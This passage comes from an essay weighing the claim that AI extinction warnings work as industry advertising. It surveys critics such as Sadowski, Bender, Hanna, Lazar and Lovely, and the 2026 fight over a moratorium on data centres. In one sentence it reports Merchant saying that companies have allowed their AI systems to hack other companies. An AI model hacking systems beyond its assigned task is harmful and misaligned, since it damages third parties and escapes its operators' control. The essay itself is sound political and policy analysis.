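Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, although it should have if the distraction claim were right. On the same five-point scale, participants' rating of AI's capability to cause these harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. It rose by 0.12 in the third, but that increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The main result in favor of the distraction claim came from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on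 a ten-point scale. After correction, this fall just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and there was no such fall in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The result is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, but Hoes and Gilardi measured only what individuals said after reading five headlines. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than this evidence allows when it treats the result as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a research funder has a fixed budget, so extinction could take up their time and money even if nobody's opinion of present harms changed.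 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Who else gives the warning

The fear that AI could cause human extinction is older than today's AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself, to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. This history is evidence against the claim that the companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. A critic can reply that companies often use ideas they didn't invent, and that the argument is about why executives repeat this one. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes Altman at a conference in 2015, saying that AI would probably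 lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great ...". He may have been joking, but he was linking doom with business years before he had a chatbot to sell.

People with nothing obvious to sell also give the warning. Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticise it freely, and the 2023 signatories also included politicians and members of civil society groups. Some critics answer that these people have other motives. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay on the site of an AI education company, lists attention, the chance to play the saviour and business for firms that help others to comply with new laws. But almost anyone who speaks in public gains attention, including critics of AI who sell books and podcast subscriptions, so this reply would discredit them too. It would be better to grant that Hinton is sincere and argue that companies benefit from his authority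 anyway, though that means giving up any general claim that the warnings are insincere.

Part of the industry has also campaigned against doom narratives. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared them to "an apocalyptic religion". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, also objected to the focus on distant threats. Their opposition would be hard to explain if these warnings benefited every AI company. The critic's best answer is that companies have different interests. Bode argues that the big ones want rules that burden smaller and foreign competitors, and a company that expects to lose from such rules has good reason to mock the fear behind them. But this answer narrows the critic's conclusion, from doom narratives serving the industry to their serving some of the leading companies.

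### A hostile public

If the warnings are advertising, they have not made AI popular. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited in The State of AI, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. In April, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an attack with a Molotov cocktail.

The warnings may not be the main cause of this hostility. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, but that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the Quinnipiac poll doesn't show whether doom narratives have backfired or helped.

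A critic can also reply that the warnings were aimed at investors and governments, who decide how much money and freedom AI companies get, rather than at the public. A forecast that frightens voters might still impress a fund manager. This is plausible, but without further evidence it makes the argument very hard to refute, because public enthusiasm would support it while public anger would not count against it.

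Internal documents could support the reply. Historians can describe the tobacco companies' strategy in detail because lawsuits forced the companies to release their papers, and an email recommending extinction risk as a theme for a funding round would be similarly revealing. Pitch documents and investors' memos might show whether investors treated the danger as a sign of value, as a cost or as irrelevant. Researchers could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with fund managers, giving them identical company descriptions with and without a warning and asking how much they would invest.

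It is most useful for governments to compare a company's general warnings with its position on particular laws. Calo noticed that Altman, who signed the extinction statement, also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulations there became too burdensome. One case proves little, since a person can fear extinction and still think a particular law is badly written. A company that warned of catastrophe for years while opposing every binding rule meant to prevent it would be much harder to defend.

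## Sadowski's place in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Critics who agree that doom narratives help AI companies can disagree about what is wrong with the companies and what to do about it. Sadowski shares most of his complaints with the AI ethics community. He differs from its best-known members mainly in his remedy, Luddism, which is more compatible with some AI safety proposals than one would expect from his politics.

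### Critics with similar complaints

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, have argued much more directly than Sadowski that talk of existential risk works as advertising for AI. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they treat doomers and boosters as part of the same hype, since both believe the technology is enormously powerful. In an earlier Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they told regulators not to fall for talk of extinction and to deal instead with wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers out of their wages.

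Much of Bender and Hanna's case depends on a low opinion of language models. They compared the models to giant Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question, and wrote that no one could test OpenAI's claim that its systems solve problems absent from their training data. This part has aged badly, because Anthropic's agents have since written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bender and Hanna want policymakers to rely on solid research into harms, not on "junk science" from corporate labs. Sadowski also debunks marketing claims, but his explanation of hype doesn't require the models to be bad. He thinks companies hype AI because investors want profit without workers, and better research would not change what investors want.

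Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, objects to how people decide which risks count as existential. She made her best-known remarks on this in response to Geoffrey Hinton. Lovely (2024) recounts in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, that CNN asked Hinton why he had not supported Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising language models. Hinton replied that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Whittaker told Fast Company that AI's present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, who are often black, female, disabled or in insecure work. A person could accept this and still fear extinction, because she is arguing about who must be in danger, and how soon, for a risk to count as existential. Sadowski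 would probably agree with her, but his argument starts from who owns the technology.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Howard and Narayanan responded to the extinction statement as soon as it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gather wealth and power. A "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do any harm a rogue AI might do, and do it earlier. They were wary of executives who want to profit from creating a danger and also be trusted to control it. But they did not rule out extreme risks, and they wanted institutions that could handle new dangers as well as existing ones. They also asked whether a democratic majority wanted anyone to build such AI systems. They blamed unscrupulous corporations and power-hungry governments, whereas Sadowski thinks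 a scrupulous company would face the same pressure to replace its workers.

Lazar and colleagues put present harms first partly because they supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a long way off. Executives who thought otherwise, they wrote, should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Their supposition about the signatories now looks doubtful. According to Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Jacob Coxon said when he left Anthropic that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of AI killing us all by the end of the decade. If he described his colleagues correctly, the 2023 argument now supports closing the data centres.

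### Luddism as a remedy

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and their name became an insult for people who fear technology. Sadowski told Hendrix that they chose their targets carefully. When different owners kept the same kind of power loom side by side in one factory, the Luddites smashed only the looms of bosses who were notorious for underpaying people, speeding up the work or making it more dangerous. He added that workers had used the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth, for over a hundred years and attacked it only when employers began using it to exploit them.

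Sadowski concludes from this history that a modern machine doesn't deserve to exist if it causes irreparable harm and nobody can feasibly modify it. However, he doesn't think smashing machines is enough, because the harms of modern technology affect whole societies and need political solutions.

At work, this means refusing tools like Copilot for considered reasons. In government, Sadowski's model is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Under Khan, the commission made companies delete algorithms they had built on illicitly acquired data, along with the data itself. Sadowski calls this "the literal destruction and disassembly of technologies" and notes that an agency willing to enforce existing laws could do it without new ones.

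Both remedies have limits. An employee who refuses may be fired. Khan's orders depended on how a company got its data, so they could not apply to a lawfully trained model, however much harm it did.

Khan's example also weighs against the view that fear of extinction crowds out concern for present harms. Lovely records that in November 2023 two podcast hosts asked Khan how likely it was that AI would kill everyone. Khan claimed to be an optimist and said 15 percent. Khan, whom Sadowski holds up as a Luddite, gave that estimate and went on enforcing the law against ordinary corporate wrongdoing.

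### An objection from his own side

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* (2025), Blix and Glimmer, two other left-wing critics, attack the whole habit of debunking AI. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. Calling AI hype, or calling doom an advertisement, is therefore a claim about what the technology can do. They think the real trouble is the political projects that AI serves, and that these would continue even if all the hype disappeared.

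They give the example of "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to cancel the visas of foreigners over what they say online. The software will flag some of the wrong people, but those mistakes help if the aim is to deport more people and silence the rest, because anyone might be next. Similarly, an AI system can push down a skilled worker's pay without matching that worker's skill, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market without being as good as the furniture it replaced. When a company announces that AI will replace its customers' staff, it is advertising to investors and also threatening those staff.

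Sadowski had conceded most of this years earlier. In "Potemkin AI" he worried less about whether AI works than about what its funders wanted from it, and the Chinese street cameras he wrote about controlled people even though they didn't work as described. Blix and Glimmer also admit that most critics who talk about hype know that lies are only part of the problem.

But the cameras and the visa software frighten people for different reasons. Pedestrians would fear the cameras less if they knew about the clerks behind them. The visa software is frightening because it makes mistakes. Exposure, the obvious response to a Potemkin system, doesn't help here because proving those mistakes might only spread the fear.

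Sadowski's advice on Copilot has a similar weakness. He suggests, among other things, telling the boss that the tool costs too much and brings no return. Blix and Glimmer say they have no use for terms that warn investors about bad investments, and this argument is close to such a warning. AI has also improved a great deal since he gave the advice in January 2025, and the argument fails if the next version saves money. He would then have to rely on the Luddite's question of whom the machine serves, which doesn't depend on the product being bad.

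Blix and Glimmer also end with the Luddites, but they admire them for their language, including a description of the steam engine as "a demon god of factory and loom". They want the left to invent equally strong names for AI. Sadowski mocks companies for promising a cyber-god, and he might reasonably doubt that calling the technology a demon god is much better.

### The reply from the AI safety side

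Garrison Lovely wrote his Jacobin essay for socialists who dislike the AI companies as much as Sadowski does. He discloses that he has volunteered for effective altruist groups and once received a grant from one of the movement's funds. He interviewed people on both sides and found that many who fear extinction see no conflict between that fear and concern about present harms, just as people who worry about the climate in 2100 can also want to stop oil spills now. Sam Bowman, for example, signed the extinction statement and has also done research on reducing bias in AI systems.

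Lovely argues that the two worries are compatible and have the same cause. He describes artificial general intelligence as the worker capitalists dream of, one that never tires or needs bathroom breaks, and says the same abilities that attract employers would make it dangerous. This closely resembles Sadowski's perpetual value machine, except that Lovely thinks somebody may succeed in building it. In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he writes that the quarrel over extinction hides a more important divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

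He also doubts that the industry as a whole wants to spread the fear. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for a major funder of AI safety, told him that worrying about extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because a company building something that will kill everyone ought to face very strict laws. Most of the nearly 700 people who signed the statement were academics. No Amazon, Apple or IBM employees signed it, nor did any Meta executives.

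Sam Altman's public remarks became less frightening as OpenAI got closer to making a profit. Asked about the worst case in January 2023, he said it was "lights out for all of us". Testifying under oath in May, he did not mention extinction when senators asked him a similar question, and in November he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. If talk of doom were good advertising, he should have been using it more. However, he signed the public statement on AI extinction risk the month he testified.

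Lovely prefers an explanation from Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies discriminatory AI. Raji suggested that if technology companies have to be the villain, they would like the villainy to be abstract and distant. This partly supports Sadowski's side, since a company could welcome a debate about the distant future without wanting anyone to believe that its product will kill them.

The two communities have cooperated on a few things, such as opposing autonomous weapons, and both have called for whistleblower protections. But the bad feeling between them has real causes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy ignore or minimise immediate problems. Raji attributed much of the animosity to the safety side having far more money and power.

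Since then, part of the left has moved towards Lovely. Current Affairs, which published the hostile account of longtermism in 2021, has more recently published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The article argues that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and questions why ruthless private companies have so much power over the future. Its title is close to Sadowski's own view that harmful machines should be dismantled. He can reject the forecast of extinction, but because extinction would be irreparable, he can hardly object that dismantling the machine would be too drastic.

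### After Coxon's resignation

Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, has believed in the advertising argument for years. He had just published a column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" when he was a guest on *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023). In his post of 12 September 2026, he still rejects the idea of extinction by AI and mentions "doom marketing", but he now says in the subtitle that the idea "may help fuel the movement" against big technology companies.

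Merchant gives several reasons why Coxon's warning reached so many people when the warnings of 2023 were easier to dismiss. AI companies have become much richer, and the public knows more about how their executives behave, the harm AI has already done and the burden data centres place on nearby communities. If he is right, the effect of a doom narrative depends on what its audience already thinks of the company, so the same warning could have promoted a company in 2023 and counted against it in 2026.

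His reason for dismissing extinction is less convincing. He writes that AI systems do harm because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". Yet he also says that companies have "allowed" their systems to hack other companies, which suggests that the companies didn't direct the hacking. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if he was unable to hold the dog. Likewise, blaming the companies, as Merchant and Sadowski both do, doesn't settle whether they can control what they build.

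Other writers on the left disagree on the same question. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on 14 September, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept the same day, Lennard (2026) complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

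### The fight over data centres

The campaign to stop building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, has become a practical test of the dispute. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres until laws ensure that AI is safe, that workers share the gains, and that data centres don't raise electricity prices or damage the environment. Their bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without such safeguards.

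The two sponsors give different reasons for the bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). Sanders talks about the future of humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez talks mostly about surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. The announcement also quotes Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on slowing AI down. Hassabis and Amodei had said they would want other countries to slow down too, but a politician was now using the executives' words to argue for restricting them.

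Some of the opposition came from the left. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), Holly Buck of the University at Buffalo called the moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" that would probably concentrate wealth further. Buck wants democratic control of the technology instead. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) replied that a moratorium is the only leverage people have to win that control. Episode 455 of This Machine Kills, released in April, also defended moratoriums against critics on the left. In May, Sadowski and his co-host released *DC3*, their third episode on data centres.

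Sadowski's history of the Luddites gives Buck some support. The Luddites spared a machine if its owner treated people decently, and a national moratorium doesn't make that distinction. Sadowski's better defence is his advice to refuse data centres early, since a town that already relies on a data centre's taxes will find it much harder to say no.

People who disagree about existential risk already support the same moratorium on new data centers. Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong* calls the moratorium "essential" but accuses Sanders of repeating the industry's deceptive stories about existential risk. The AI Now Institute recommends a temporary national moratorium in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* and cites the Sanders bill as a strong example. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, had told Lovely that the industry used existential risk "to take all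 the air out of the room".

Support for data center moratoriums reaches well beyond these two communities. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* counts at least 100 localities that have approved a pause and at least 15 states that have considered one. The Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan backed a one-year moratorium. Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that in November conservation groups and others demanded a halt on public lands.

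This agreement may not last, because the supporters want to stop different things. Moving a planned data centre to another state is a win for the people who would have lived beside it, but it does almost nothing for someone who fears extinction, since a company can train the same model at the new site or in the data centres it already has. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control, and none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to the data-centre bill but would not comment on halting the technology.

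Sadowski's view implies that he can join such a halt without accepting his allies' reasons, because he judges a machine by what it does and for whom. He would have to keep arguing with Sanders about whether AI is as powerful as its makers say. The harder disagreement would be over whether to resume building. If a company could prove that its new model would always obey its owners, many people who fear a loss of control would have much less reason to keep the data centres closed. Sadowski could still object, because such a machine could be exactly the kind the Luddites broke.
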